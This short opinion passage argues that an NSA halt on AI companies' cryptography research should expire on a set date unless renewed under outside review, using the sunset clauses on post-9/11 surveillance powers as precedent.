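Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave American investigators new surveillance powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made most of those permanent. Three surveillance powers that still had expiry dates lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to renew them. An expiry date therefore doesn't guarantee that a power will end, but it does force legislators to decide whether to keep it.

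The same question has now come up in cryptography. Soghoian, citing Reuters, reports that the NSA has shut down the AI companies' research in this area and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. There is a reasonable case for a short halt, because every new attack is more dangerous while so many systems still use the old methods. But Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, though the companies have their own reasons for wanting to continue.

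A halt that expires on a set date unless the NSA justifies renewing it would protect systems during the switch and be less likely to become permanent. Someone outside the NSA should review that justification, because the agency also breaks codes and could benefit from keeping weaknesses secret.
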